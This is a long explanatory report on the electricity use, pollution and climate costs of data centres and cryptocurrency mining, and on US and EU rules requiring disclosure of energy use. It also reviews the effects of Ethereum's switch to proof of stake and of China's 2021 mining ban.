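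The city of Plattsburgh has a fixed allotment of cheap hydropower and must buy anything beyond that at market prices. When cryptocurrency miners pushed the city over its allotment, the more expensive power raised everyone's bills. Local governments collected more business tax from the miners, but Benetton and colleagues found that the extra tax offset only a small part of the higher bills.

The New York totals depend on a model of what would have happened without mining. They also come from an area with unusually cheap power, so they don't show that a mine raises bills everywhere. But the method gives convincing evidence that mining raised Plattsburgh's electricity costs, since it is hard to see how the world bitcoin price could have raised them any other way.

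In China the government fixed electricity prices, so extra demand led to rationing instead of higher bills. Benetton and colleagues compared 52 inland city areas. After cryptocurrency miners arrived, investment in buildings and equipment fell by 19% a year and wages by 10%, according to a summary by SSTI, an American nonprofit that works on innovation policy. But the wage effect is surprisingly large, and cities that attracted miners may have differed from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

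### Air pollution from gas turbines

The most direct evidence of pollution comes from Southaven, Mississippi, where a fleet of gas turbines powers the Colossus 2 AI data centre. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* used satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs and helps to form fine particles. From April to July 2026, levels near the turbines were about 50% higher than at the same hours and dates in the two previous years. In data from a second satellite, the increase was the most unusual among 656 American urban locations.

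The pollution grew as the fleet expanded, and it spread downwind. Two nearby power plants would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause this pollution. About 116,000 people live in the affected area, and 76% of them are Black. The nearest official monitor for the gas is 25 kilometres away.

Counting deaths requires more assumptions than measuring the gas. The researchers estimated the turbines' emissions and used an air-quality model to track the particles that form from them. They calculated that these particles cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, valued at $49 million. Using a more recent estimate of how dangerous fine particles are would nearly double the number of deaths. Neither figure includes the effects of ozone, childhood asthma or the particles that the turbines emit directly.

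Economists base the money value of preventing a death on what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, or what extra wages they demand to accept a small increase, rather than on earnings or medical bills. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a risk that will kill one of them, together they value preventing that death at $10 million.

### Air pollution from the grid

The electricity that most data centres take from the grid causes much more harm in total. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a study co-led by Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, divides the United States into 14 grid regions. It attributes to data centres a share of each region's power plant pollution equal to their share of its electricity use. It then adds an estimate for diesel backup generators and uses a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) model to calculate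 the health effects of the emissions. The estimate for 2023 is about 430 deaths and $6.7 billion in health costs, including $0.5 billion from backup generators. The study projects a cost of $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion in 2028.

These figures cover all data centres, so news reports are wrong to treat them as the health cost of AI. They also depend on an EPA inventory that reflects regulations as of May 2018, so they could misstate how dirty power plants are now. The researchers describe the model as a screening tool that can't assess a particular site. They estimate that data centres account for about 1.3% of the health cost of burning fuel in American power plants, factories and buildings, although the cost per household in the worst-affected county was seven times the national average.

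Muller used actual power-plant data for 2025 and got a lower result for more electricity.

| Estimate | Electricity (TWh) | Health cost ($ billion) | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 2023 | 176 | 6.7 | $38 |
| Muller, 2025 | 251 | 4.6 | $18 |

Muller counted only deaths, while Han and colleagues also counted illness. Muller also used newer emissions data for the main pollutants and a different air-quality model. Their estimates differ by a factor of two, which is a fair indication of how uncertain these figures are, even if the value placed on a life is accepted. For comparison, the Southaven turbines' emissions imply a cost of $9 to $10 per megawatt-hour. That figure leaves out several pollutants, but it suggests that the most visible source of pollution need not be the most harmful per unit of electricity.

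Both estimates use average emissions. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2025) tried to estimate marginal emissions instead, by identifying the power plants that generate more to meet Bitcoin mines' demand. *The environmental burden of the United States' bitcoin mining boom* covered 34 large mines from August 2022 to July 2023. The mines used 32.3 TWh, and the researchers attributed 85% of it to fossil fuels. They estimated that this electricity use exposed 1.9 million people, often hundreds of miles from the mines, to at least 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre of additional fine-particle pollution.

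An extra 0.1 micrograms is about 1% of the American annual limit of 9 micrograms, but the EPA assumes that no level is completely safe. Under the risk formulas that Han and colleagues use, this increase raises the death rate by 0.06% to 0.11%. If about 17,000 of the 1.9 million people die in a normal year, the extra particles would cause roughly 11 to 19 more deaths. This is only a rough estimate, because some of those people breathed more than the minimum and people outside the group breathed some too.

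The 85% share is disputable because it estimates marginal supply, which nobody can observe directly. It is also a poor guide to the average electricity that miners use. Muller uses grid averages and also finds mining unusually harmful. The 121 mines on his list used 20% of the electricity but caused a quarter of the damage.

### Putting a price on carbon

Climate damage in money is the number of tonnes emitted multiplied by the social cost of carbon, the estimated harm from one more tonne over the whole time it affects the climate. Muller's figures imply that power plants emitted about 105 million tonnes to supply data centres in 2025. He values each tonne at about $190, a figure from the EPA in 2023:

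105 million tonnes × $190 = about $20 billion

An earlier Biden administration estimate was about $50 a tonne, which would give only $5.3 billion. Much of the difference comes from how much weight economists give to future damage. Damage of $1,000 in 100 years counts as $138 today at a discount rate of 2% a year, but as $52 at 3%. Economists can argue for either rate, so better measurement of electricity use would not settle which estimate is right. Economists also have to predict how much a warmer climate will harm people who may be richer and better protected than people today.

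Jones, Goodkind and Berrens (2022) applied this method to Bitcoin in *Economic estimation of Bitcoin mining's climate damages demonstrates closer resemblance to digital crude than digital gold*. They found that, at $100 a tonne, each dollar's worth of bitcoin mined from 2016 to 2021 caused 35 cents of climate damage on average. By the same measure, beef caused 33 cents, petrol 41 and gold 4.

This ratio depends as much on the bitcoin price as on pollution. The latest Cambridge estimate of 48 million tonnes a year is about 292 tonnes for each new coin, or $29,200 of damage at $100 a tonne. The same damage equals 23% of the coin's value at the October 2025 peak of $126,000 and 71% at the low of December 2026.

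Supporters of Bitcoin can also object that mining protects all existing coins, so comparing the damage with the value of new coins alone makes the damage look too large. Economists are cautious about the comparison for a different reason: a coin's price reflects what a buyer will pay, not what society gains. If people buy bitcoin mainly to sell it at a higher price, much of that value is a transfer from one person to another. The total damage is more useful for policy than the ratio. At 48 million tonnes, it would be $4.8 billion a year at $100 a tonne or $9.1 billion at $190.

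### Do the benefits to others make up for it?

Data centres bring some benefits to people who neither own nor use them. Yue and Zeng found that after a metropolitan county's first data centre opened, employment rose by about 4% and wages by 5.5% in the long run. The gains were negligible in less populated counties. Alvarez and colleagues found more data-processing jobs and businesses, but their estimate for total employment was no longer statistically significant when they compared counties within the same state. House prices rose too, which helps owners and hurts people who rent or want to buy.

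The claim that AI will save more energy than it uses is much less certain. In its April 2025 report on energy and AI, the IEA estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035. In buildings, better control of heating and cooling could save around 300 TWh of electricity a year. That is less than the 465 TWh the agency expects data centres to add to their annual use between 2025 and 2030, but AI could also save fuel in factories and transport.

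The IEA's figures show what is technically possible and are not a forecast. The agency said that nothing then under way would ensure such wide adoption, and that rebound effects could cancel some of the savings. Many of the applications, such as software that adjusts a building's heating, also need little computing, so most of the savings might be available without most of the new data centres. A fair comparison would weigh the energy each application saves against the energy it uses.

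Cryptocurrency miners' ability to switch off when power is scarce is better documented than the boost they are claimed to give wind and solar farms. But grid operators often pay them to switch off, so this is partly a service that miners sell.

### Local, regional and global costs

Higher bills affect a utility's customers or, in the PJM grid region, people across much of the eastern United States. A household in New Jersey can therefore pay more because of forecast demand from a data centre in Virginia. Data centres pay the higher capacity price for their own demand but not the increase they cause for others.

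Air pollution harms people near its source and across the wider region. Most people in the Southaven hotspot live across the state line in Tennessee, but half of the estimated deaths occur more than about 150 kilometres away. Mississippi allowed the turbines, but 82% of the estimated deaths occur in other states. Over 30 years, equipment that removes most nitrogen oxides from the exhaust would prevent damage worth about 1.5 times the equipment's cost. The benefit would be less than the cost if Mississippi counted only harm to its own residents, or if regulators considered only one temporary stay of the turbines at the site.

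A company could reduce these harms by choosing different places for its computing. In a simulation based on one technology company's American sites, Han and colleagues cut the health cost by about a quarter without increasing carbon emissions. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, conclude that location policy would do little, because about 97% of the projected growth in pollution from 2024 to 2030 comes from the amount of new capacity. But they analysed the places where companies already plan to build, so their result shows that current plans won't make the average site much cleaner or dirtier. Companies might still reduce pollution by building elsewhere.

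Climate damage is global, so the state or country that hosts a data centre bears only a small part of it. Power plants already pay for some of their carbon in the European Union and in American states such as Maryland and New Jersey, at prices well below $190 a tonne. Some plants also pay to control or emit other pollutants, under pollution permits and tradable allowances. Muller doesn't subtract any of these payments from the $24.6 billion, so the damage left out of electricity prices is somewhat smaller than that.

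## What must operators disclose about their energy use?

Operators of larger data centres in the European Union must report their energy use every year, but the public sees only national totals. As of early December 2026, no federal rule in the United States requires data centres or cryptocurrency mines to report theirs. A federal agency tried to survey miners in 2024 but dropped the survey after they sued. It has now proposed a yearly survey of data centres. EU disclosure rules also cover AI models and cryptocurrencies, but regulators do not publish the figures for models, and most of the figures for cryptocurrencies are outsiders' estimates.

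### Data centres in the European Union

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires annual reports from data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. Sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. Owners or operators submit the reports to a European database, in some countries through the national government. The first reports were due by 15 September 2024, and later ones are due by 15 May each year.

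Operators report the site's total energy use and how much of that energy reached the computing equipment. These two figures give the site's PUE. Operators also report water use, the heat they pass on to other users, their renewable energy, and the capacity of their servers and storage. The renewable figure counts certificates, as market-based accounting does.

Most operators did not report by the first deadline. The European Commission's first technical report on the scheme, published in 2025, put the response rate at a little over a third. If the missing sites are less efficient than the others, the published averages overstate the industry's efficiency. For example, if the sites that reported account for 36% of computing energy and average a PUE of 1.3, while the rest average 1.6, the published average would be 1.3 and the true one about 1.5. National governments are responsible for penalties,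 so the response rate depends partly on how seriously each government takes the rule.

The Directive requires operators to publish the information themselves unless the law protects it as a trade secret. But under the 2024 regulation that set up the database, the Commission and national governments must keep each site's figures confidential, and they publish totals and averages by country. Someone who lives beside a data centre in Ireland can look up the Irish total, but can't look up the figures for that data centre unless its owner chooses to publish them. The Commission also wants to use the data in a planned system of efficiency ratings.

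### AI models and crypto-assets under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation that includes each model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A developer who doesn't know the energy use can estimate it from the amount of computation. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while developers of older ones have until August 2027. Open models are exempt unless they are powerful enough for the law to treat them as a systemic risk.

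Developers give this documentation to the EU's AI Office when it asks, and nobody has to publish the energy figure. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. Its November 2025 "digital omnibus" proposal mainly concerned later deadlines for high-risk uses of AI and did not postpone the documentation duty.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 includes a form on which developers report the energy used for training, in megawatt-hours. For inference, they report only the amount of computation in a test, because the energy also depends on the hardware and on how many requests a server handles together. That is a fair technical reason, but the form therefore omits the energy used for inference, which probably accounts for most of the electricity a popular model uses over its life. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security,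 although the legal duty applies to both.

Under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), a firm that offers a coin to the public must describe the coin's environmental effects in a document for buyers, and exchanges must show the information on their websites. The rules on service providers took effect at the end of 2024, but countries could give existing firms until July 2026 to obtain a licence.

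The main figure is the electricity that a coin's network uses in a year. If this exceeds 500,000 kilowatt-hours, the firm must also disclose the renewable share, the greenhouse gas emissions and the average energy per transaction. Bitcoin's network uses that much electricity in under two minutes. Its average per transaction is easy to mistake for the electricity that one more payment would use.

Miners report nothing under MiCA. Bitcoin has no issuer that could collect their energy data, so an exchange has to use an estimate, often one it buys from a data firm. The figure on an exchange's website therefore has the same weaknesses as the Cambridge index. Because it appears in an official disclosure, a buyer may not realise this.

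### The failed survey of American miners

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal government's energy statistics agency, obtained emergency permission in January 2024 to survey cryptocurrency miners. It sought details of each facility, its energy use and demand, and the number of machines installed, according to the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators. Miners had to answer, and EIA documents show that the questionnaire included a warning of criminal fines and civil penalties for those who didn't.

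The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued, objecting that the agency had skipped the full review a new survey normally needs and had asked for proprietary data in some questions. The objection about procedure was the stronger one, since American agencies normally have to publish a proposed survey and take comments before they can require answers. On 1 March the agency withdrew the survey, and it agreed to destroy any data it had already collected, Utility Dive reported. The two sides settled, so no court gave a final ruling on whether the government may ask miners these questions.

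EIA then announced that it would start again with public comments. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that had pressed for reporting, welcomed the second attempt in *U.S. Energy Information Administration to Advance New Survey*. Supporters of mining proposed at an agency briefing that the survey cover all data centres instead of singling out cryptocurrency, according to Inside Climate News' *US Government Launches New Attempt to Gather Data on Electricity Usage*. They had a point, because a kilowatt-hour puts the same load on the grid whichever industry uses it. But a wider survey takes longer to design, and more than two years later the government had not completed a survey of either kind.

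Without the survey, the agency had to rely on information it could find itself. It had a list of 137 American cryptocurrency mines but knew both the location and the capacity of only 52, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### From three pilots to a proposed national survey

On 25 March 2026 the agency launched three voluntary pilot studies of data centres. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington State and the area around Washington, DC, and asked each for the energy use of at least one site. It used web forms in the two states and interviews around Washington, DC. The questions covered energy sources, electricity use, servers and cooling.

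On the same day Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, urged the agency to make reporting compulsory. They wanted it to cover data centres' hourly, annual and peak electricity use and the prices they pay (letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren). The agency's administrator, Tristan Abbey, replied on 9 April that the pilots were a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey. A second group of pilots would cover at least three more states and finish by 30 September. Abbey wrote that the questions would include on-site generation, but that the results would not count as official statistics (EIA's reply to Warren).

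In a press release a week later, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the pilots were voluntary, covered a fraction of the country's data centres and required only one site from each company. The last limit matters most for accuracy, because a company that can choose which site to report has an incentive to choose its best. That does little harm when the aim is to test whether respondents understand the questions, but it would make a national total unreliable.

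The agency proposed the national survey on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes the official notice:

- **Who would report:** data centres designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment, about 1,400 respondents in all.
- **What they would report:** energy use and related physical and operating characteristics, once a year, for the year before. The notice contains no list of questions.
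- **What the public would see:** national statistics only. A 2018 confidentiality law protects each respondent's answers.
- **What happens next:** comments close on 26 January 2027, the White House budget office must approve the form, and the agency wants to run the survey later that year.

Voltgrid News points out that the notice doesn't state whether companies would have to answer, though Abbey's letter suggests they would. Whether answering is mandatory matters a lot, judging by Europe, where most operators failed to report in the first round even though the law required it.

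It is also unclear whether the survey would include cryptocurrency mines. Neither Voltgrid News nor 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) mentions them in describing the proposal. The definition covers buildings, or marked-off parts of buildings, that house servers, storage and networking equipment, together with their power and cooling systems. A mining machine is a computer that can do only one kind of calculation, so a miner could argue that it isn't a server. The agency could settle this with one sentence in the final form. If it doesn't, the first official total will have the same ambiguity that makes existing totals so hard to compare.

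### Reporting by utilities

Congress has passed a bill that would count the electricity in a second way, by making utilities report their sales to data centres separately. The requirement is part of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a large bill mainly about permits for energy projects, according to Edwards (2026) in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. EIA would have to add computing sites to Form 861, which utilities already use to report their sales, according to 商傳媒. The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November. The House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, and it was with President Donald Trump the next day, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers*.

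Utilities already meter their customers, so their figures don't depend on an operator's willingness to answer. But a utility's sales figures leave out power that a site generates for itself. The gas turbines at Colossus 2 could supply a city's worth of electricity without adding anything to the sales reported on Form 861. A utility may also not know that a warehouse it supplies contains servers. The survey of operators could fill both gaps, and where a site takes all its power from the grid, the agency could check the operator's return against the utility's.

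商傳媒 reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal requiring utilities to enter customers of 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads, including in the PJM region. The register should help planners prepare for a sudden loss of demand, but it would be less useful for calculating national energy use because it records how much power a site might draw and leaves out small sites.

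### Bills that would go further

Several bills would require more than the agency has proposed. The Clean Cloud Act of 2025 and the Data Center Transparency Act both cover what information the government collects from data centres and cryptocurrency mines, and how often, so they would remove the doubt about mines. The Congressional Research Service listed both as pending in April 2026, and they will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

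Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced a newer bill, the Data Center Oversight Act, at the end of October 2026. It would require operators to disclose information that residents near these sites want: who owns a site, how much energy and water it uses, which supply costs could end up on other customers' bills, and whether the operator has signed secrecy agreements with public officials. EIA would publish the information and could cover proposed sites as well as existing ones. Edwards (2026) reports in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* that companies could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to report or misleading the agency.

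Under another bill in the U.S. Congress, operators would report existing, planned and expanded sites to state and federal agencies, and a local government affected by a site could ask to see the report. This would help a town council decide on a permit, even if the figures never became public.

### Voluntary ratings and international standards

The AI Energy Score compares models instead of buildings. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, launched it in February 2025 with Salesforce, Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University. The organisers give each model 1,000 standard requests for a task, such as writing text or making an image, one at a time, and measure the energy the chips use. Models receive one to five stars, and five means a model used little energy compared with others on the same task.

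The stars are relative, so a model can lose one because its competitors became more efficient. They also don't reflect the quality of the answers. A small model that gets most questions wrong can have five stars, but a buyer who has to ask it three times may use more electricity than with a better three-star model.

Anyone can test an open model, so models from Meta, Microsoft and Google were easy to include. The developer of a closed model has to run the test itself and send in the results. Salesforce and Cohere agreed to do so, but the ratings at launch included none of the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Google's study of its own prompts used a different method, so its result can't be compared with the ratings.

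International standards could specify what such measurements must count. The ISO/IEC 30134 series defines PUE and similar measures for data centre buildings, and ISO/IEC 21031, published in 2024, gives a method for calculating software's carbon emissions per functional unit. The engineering association IEEE has been working on a standard for the environmental effects of AI, and the AI Act requires the Commission to request European standards on AI's use of energy and other resources.

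The method in ISO/IEC 21031 lets the user choose the functional unit, which could be one request, one customer or one hour. A company can therefore follow the method and still publish a figure that can't be compared with a rival's. To make chatbot figures comparable, a standard would also have to specify the length of the answer, the number of requests on the server and how to count idle machines. Companies that do badly under any of these rules will resist the standard.

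### Trade secrets, security and burden

The miners who sued in 2024 said the government was asking for business secrets, and they had some grounds for concern. A rival that knows how much electricity a mine uses and how many guesses it makes can work out how efficient the mine's machines are. If the rival also knows the mine's power price, it can estimate how far bitcoin's price would have to fall before the mine shuts down. A site's monthly power use might also reveal when an AI developer began a large training run.

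But operators can be required to tell the government about their energy use without having to tell their rivals. EIA would publish only national figures from its proposed survey, for a year already over. Some operators also publish much of this information when they want to raise money, as SpaceX did with the server power at its Memphis sites. Earthjustice's *Cryptocurrency Miners Need to Report their Energy Use* adds that other major energy-using industries already report theirs. These arguments are convincing for national statistics, but less so for the hourly data or prices at a named site that Warren and Hawley wanted, because a supplier could use that information when negotiating with the site.

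Confidentiality can also leave local communities uninformed. Jackie Sawicky of the Texas Coalition Against Cryptomining told Inside Climate News that mining companies set up "in secret" in communities that don't expect them. National totals will not help those communities. A sensible compromise would be to publish each site's yearly electricity use after a delay while keeping prices, hourly use and machine counts confidential. Residents could compare a year-old total with what the company promised when it applied for a permit, and competitors would learn little from it.

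The security argument against disclosure is that a public list of sites and their power supplies would help an attacker. That is a good reason to protect wiring plans and the location of backup equipment, but a weak one for hiding yearly consumption, since the buildings are visible in satellite images and researchers have already mapped 403 of the largest. Grid operators also need to know about large computing sites for security reasons, because a sudden drop of hundreds of megawatts in demand can disturb the whole network.

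The burden of the proposed American survey looks small. The agency expects respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours and about $1.16 million a year on it, or nearly nine hours and $830 each. American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, which would cost about $26 billion at the average commercial price of $134 per megawatt-hour. Reporting would add less than 0.005% to that bill. The actual cost of reporting may be higher, because the agency made these estimates itself and has not yet published the questions.

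Breaking the total down by type of work would cost much more. In *Information is Power* (2026), ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, recommends that Congress require separate figures for computing equipment, cooling and power delivery, and for training and inference. Operators can meter the first three. But many data centres rent space to other companies and don't know what their tenants' servers are doing, so the tenants would have to report as well. They would also need a common rule for what counts as training.

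### Which disputes the disclosures could settle

American lawmakers still work with old estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), updated in May, gives them Berkeley Lab's estimated total for 2023. Each disclosure from operators could replace a different estimate.

| Disclosure | Disputed figure it could test | What would still be missing |
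|---|---|---|
| EU data centre database | The average PUE of European data centres | Sites that fail to report |
| AI Act documentation | Training energy, for which estimates for GPT-4 run from 7.2 to 43 GWh | Public access and energy for inference |
| MiCA disclosures | None for Bitcoin, because exchanges rely on existing estimates | Readings from miners |
| Withdrawn US survey of miners | Whether 101 American mines used 70 TWh a year, at 80% of capacity, or 54, at 60% | Everything, since the agency gave up the data |
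| Proposed US survey of data centres | Berkeley Lab's national total | Individual sites, and perhaps mines |
| US utilities' sales to data centres | The claim that data centres use 7% of American electricity | Power generated on site |
| AI Energy Score | Which of two open models needs less energy for the same task | Leading closed models and busy servers |

The largest uncertainty in Berkeley Lab's forecast for 2030 is how busy the servers that answer requests are and how much power they draw when idle. The proposed American survey could help reduce that uncertainty, as well as check a total, if the agency asked operators how many AI servers they have and how much energy reached them. At the two average draws in the earlier example, 3.2 and 4.5 kilowatts per server, a site with 10,000 AI servers would use about 280 or 394 GWh a year for computing. The agency could work out from the operators'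 answers which draw is closer, and publish the national average without revealing anything about a single company.

The survey would not show how much electricity a chatbot uses per request. ARI cites the wide range of estimates per request as a reason for mandatory reporting by data centres, but calculating the average means dividing a building's yearly total by the number of requests. If a site used 100 GWh for inference in a year, the average would be 0.5 watt-hours for 200 billion requests and 5 watt-hours for 20 billion. Only the company that runs the service knows how many requests it handled, and no American or European rule requires it to publish that number.

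## Have bans, taxes and redesign reduced the electricity used by cryptocurrency?

Redesign has worked best. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, cut its electricity use by more than 99.9% in September 2022 by changing how it secures its blockchain, and most of the computing power behind it soon left mining altogether. China's 2021 ban on mining also reduced electricity use for a time, but much of the mining moved abroad and some later returned to China. Nobody appears to have shown that New York's two-year moratorium had any effect. Proposals to restrict proof of work in the European Union and to tax mining in the United States never became law.

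Mining moves easily because the Bitcoin network pays the same reward wherever miners are. If a country with half the world's mining machines banned them, the remaining miners would share the whole reward once the software had made guessing easier, so each machine would earn twice as much. Owners in other countries would switch old machines back on and order new ones until mining was no more profitable than before the ban. A national ban therefore lowers mining's worldwide electricity use only while miners lack machines or places to plug them in, or if power costs more where they end up.

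### How Ethereum replaced mining

Under proof of stake, validators replace miners. Each must lock up at least 32 ether, Ethereum's own currency, as a deposit. The software picks a validator at random to propose each block, and others check the block. Someone with ten times the deposit gets ten times as many turns on average, but a faster computer brings no advantage. Validators who neglect their duties earn nothing, and those who commit serious violations lose part of their deposit.

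Ethereum's developers had discussed the change since 2014 and launched a separate proof-of-stake chain in December 2020, as Neumueller explains in *Blockchain sustainability beyond Bitcoin*. They joined it to the main network on 15 September 2022, an event known as the Merge, and ether mining ended immediately.

Neumueller estimates that the network was drawing 2.44 gigawatts the day before, or 21.4 TWh a year. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used much the same method as for Bitcoin and assumed a power price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It gave every profitable machine equal weight, which inflated its original Bitcoin estimate for 2021, so the Ethereum figure could be too high. However, two other estimates were similar, at 21.4 and 22.0 TWh. Digiconomist's estimate was 78 TWh, which de Vries acknowledges was close to the most electricity that miners could have afforded.

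The network's current electricity use is much easier to measure. For *Ethereum After the Merge*, Neumueller counted about 8,522 computers on the network and measured the power drawn by typical machines. A small home machine drew 18 watts and a workstation drew 152. The average across the network was about 105 watts, which gives a total of 0.9 megawatts, or 7.87 gigawatt-hours a year. That is 99.96% less than before the Merge.

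Uncertainty about how much electricity the old network used barely affects the estimated percentage reduction. In *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability*, de Vries (2022) calculated that the old network would have drawn 418 megawatts if every miner had owned the most efficient machine on sale. He estimated that the new network draws at most 0.675 megawatts, so even then the reduction would be 99.84%. The absolute saving is far less certain, because his upper limit for the old network was 9,200 megawatts.

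### Where Ethereum's machines went

Most Ethereum miners used graphics cards, which can also mine some other coins. In *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023) measured how much of Ethereum's hashrate, the number of guesses its miners made per second, moved to those coins. Hashrates can't be compared directly between coins, because a typical card makes about twice as many guesses per second for a coin called Ergo as it did for Ethereum, so they used the performance of 12 cards to convert every network's hashrate into Ethereum's terms. At least 41% of Ethereum's hashrate moved to other coins at first, but only about 12% was still there after five months. If the machines still mining those coins were as efficient as Ethereum's average, they used about 2.6 TWh a year, so the lasting reduction in mining's electricity use was nearly 19 TWh a year.

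Most miners stopped mining because the other coins paid so little. According to de Vries, Ethereum's miners had been earning about $22.1 million a day, or roughly 38 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity used. Kiffer and colleagues found that income for the same amount of computing fell by 88%, which leaves less than 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Few people can buy power that cheaply at home. Some miners continued because they expected the coins to rise in value or because they used the machines' heat.

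Some machines kept using electricity after they left mining. The mining companies Hut 8 and HIVE turned their graphics cards to AI and other computing. Gamers could also buy used cards, but would run them for only a few hours a day. Bitcoin miners moved into some of the space that Ethereum miners had left. Between 250,000 and 500,000 new Bitcoin machines were reportedly sitting unused at the time for lack of room. At about 3 kilowatts each, 250,000 machines would draw 0.75 gigawatts, nearly a third of what Ethereum had used. Their owners would probably have found space eventually, so the Merge may only have let them switch the machines on sooner.

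*The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) estimates from hourly electricity data that the Merge cut demand in the United States by 6.8 to 16.6 gigawatts. This is not believable, because Ethereum drew about 2.4 gigawatts worldwide, and Neumüller estimates that North America had only about 12% of its mining, or 0.3 gigawatts. American demand also falls in mid-September as the weather cools. The researchers adjusted for weather, but an error of 1% in national demand would be about 5 gigawatts, many times larger than the real effect.

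### Why Bitcoin still uses proof of work

Bitcoin's software could change in the same way, but few of its supporters want it to. Greenpeace launched a campaign for the change in March 2022, and de Vries reports that it met with hostility because many people value Bitcoin for how rarely its rules change. Nobody has the authority to impose new rules. Between 2015 and 2017, some users tried to let each block hold more data, but only a small part of the community adopted their version, which became a separate coin called Bitcoin Cash. A proof-of-stake version could also become a separate coin, with the original keeping most of the value and therefore most of the mining. Miners also have a strong reason to resist the change, because their machines are useful only for mining.

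The dispute is partly about security. Defenders of proof of work argue that an attacker has to buy machines and keep paying for power, whereas someone who acquired most of the deposits in a proof-of-stake network could control it at little further cost. Supporters of proof of stake reply that the attacker would have more to lose, because the network can destroy a dishonest validator's deposit, while a Bitcoin attacker would still own the machines afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service, attackers have taken over some smaller proof-of-work blockchains, but never Bitcoin's. Ethereum has now run on proof of stake for four years without a successful takeover, which is encouraging, though Bitcoin's record is much longer.

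Critics also consider it unfair that proof of stake gives new coins to people who already own coins. The 32 ether needed to run a validator cost about $54,000 just before the Merge, far more than a mining machine. But mining favours the wealthy too, because large firms get cheaper power and equipment. Staking pays roughly the same percentage on small and large deposits.

Concentration is a problem for both systems. In April 2023 the three largest organisations ran more than half of Ethereum's validators, according to Neumueller, and in 2026 three hosting companies housed about 40% of its computers. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating power in the largest stakeholders could undermine the idea of a network without a central authority. But four mining pools, groups whose members share their rewards, had 44% of Bitcoin's hashrate in October 2021. George and colleagues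 note that in 2018, 77% of Bitcoin mining was in China and one company, Bitmain, made 70% of the machines. A miner can leave a pool within minutes, while withdrawing an Ethereum deposit can take days or longer, but Bitcoin's history still makes concentration a weak reason to prefer proof of work.

### China's ban

On 21 May 2021 a committee of China's State Council promised a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. Within a month the four main mining provinces had issued strict orders against mining, and Sichuan had told electricity companies to cut miners off. Bitcoin's hashrate fell by 71% between its highest and lowest days, or by 53% on a seven-day average. It recovered quickly as machines came back into use. Fortune's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining?* (2021) reported in early September that the hashrate had risen by as much as 55% since early July. By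 the end of the year it had not passed its old peak.

Two independent figures suggest that miners in China switched off after the ban. De Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues (2022) report in *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* that 44% of the network was in China just before the ban, based on internet addresses collected by mining pools. By early July the network's hashrate had fallen by 45%.

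Many miners soon restarted. Forkast reported that the same kind of data showed no mining in China in July and August 2021, then 30 exahashes a second in September and 21% of the world's mining in January 2022. Miners are unlikely to have built that much capacity in a month, so some had probably restarted earlier and hidden their location by using foreign internet addresses. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) also describes a rise in covert mining after the ban.

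This mining continued for years, and in November 2025 China was back in third place with 14% of the world's Bitcoin mining, according to industry data in Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025). Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025) gives another firm's estimate of 15% to 20%. If Bitcoin uses 190 TWh a year, shares of 14% to 20% would mean 27 to 38 TWh. Before the ban, China had 44% of a 13-gigawatt network, or about 50 TWh a year. China therefore probably has less mining than it did, but the ban has not come close to ending it.

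George and colleagues measured the ban's effect on electricity use by comparing China's four mining provinces with the rest of the country. The ban cut consumption in those provinces by about 4.7 TWh a month, or 6.4 gigawatts on average. This estimate is plausible because it is close to the 5.7 gigawatts implied by China's share of the network. In five American mining states, consumption rose by 2.1 TWh a month relative to other states. Chinese exports of mining equipment to other mining countries grew by 30% relative to exports of similar products.

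The researchers conclude that the move to the United States cancelled 31% of the electricity saving and 37% of the reduction in fossil-fuel generation. These percentages are probably too low, because they come from a joint calculation in which Chinese consumption falls by 6.8 TWh a month, or 9.3 gigawatts, far more than China's Bitcoin miners are likely to have used. Dividing the researchers' separate estimates for the United States by those for China gives 44% and 54%. Neither calculation includes Kazakhstan, where many other miners went. But some of the American growth might have happened without the ban, because mining was very profitable in 2021.

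The ban saved electricity over the two years studied, even after accounting for miners who moved elsewhere. But Bitcoin's total electricity use still rose in 2022 and had roughly doubled by the end of 2025.

### Did the ban make Bitcoin dirtier?

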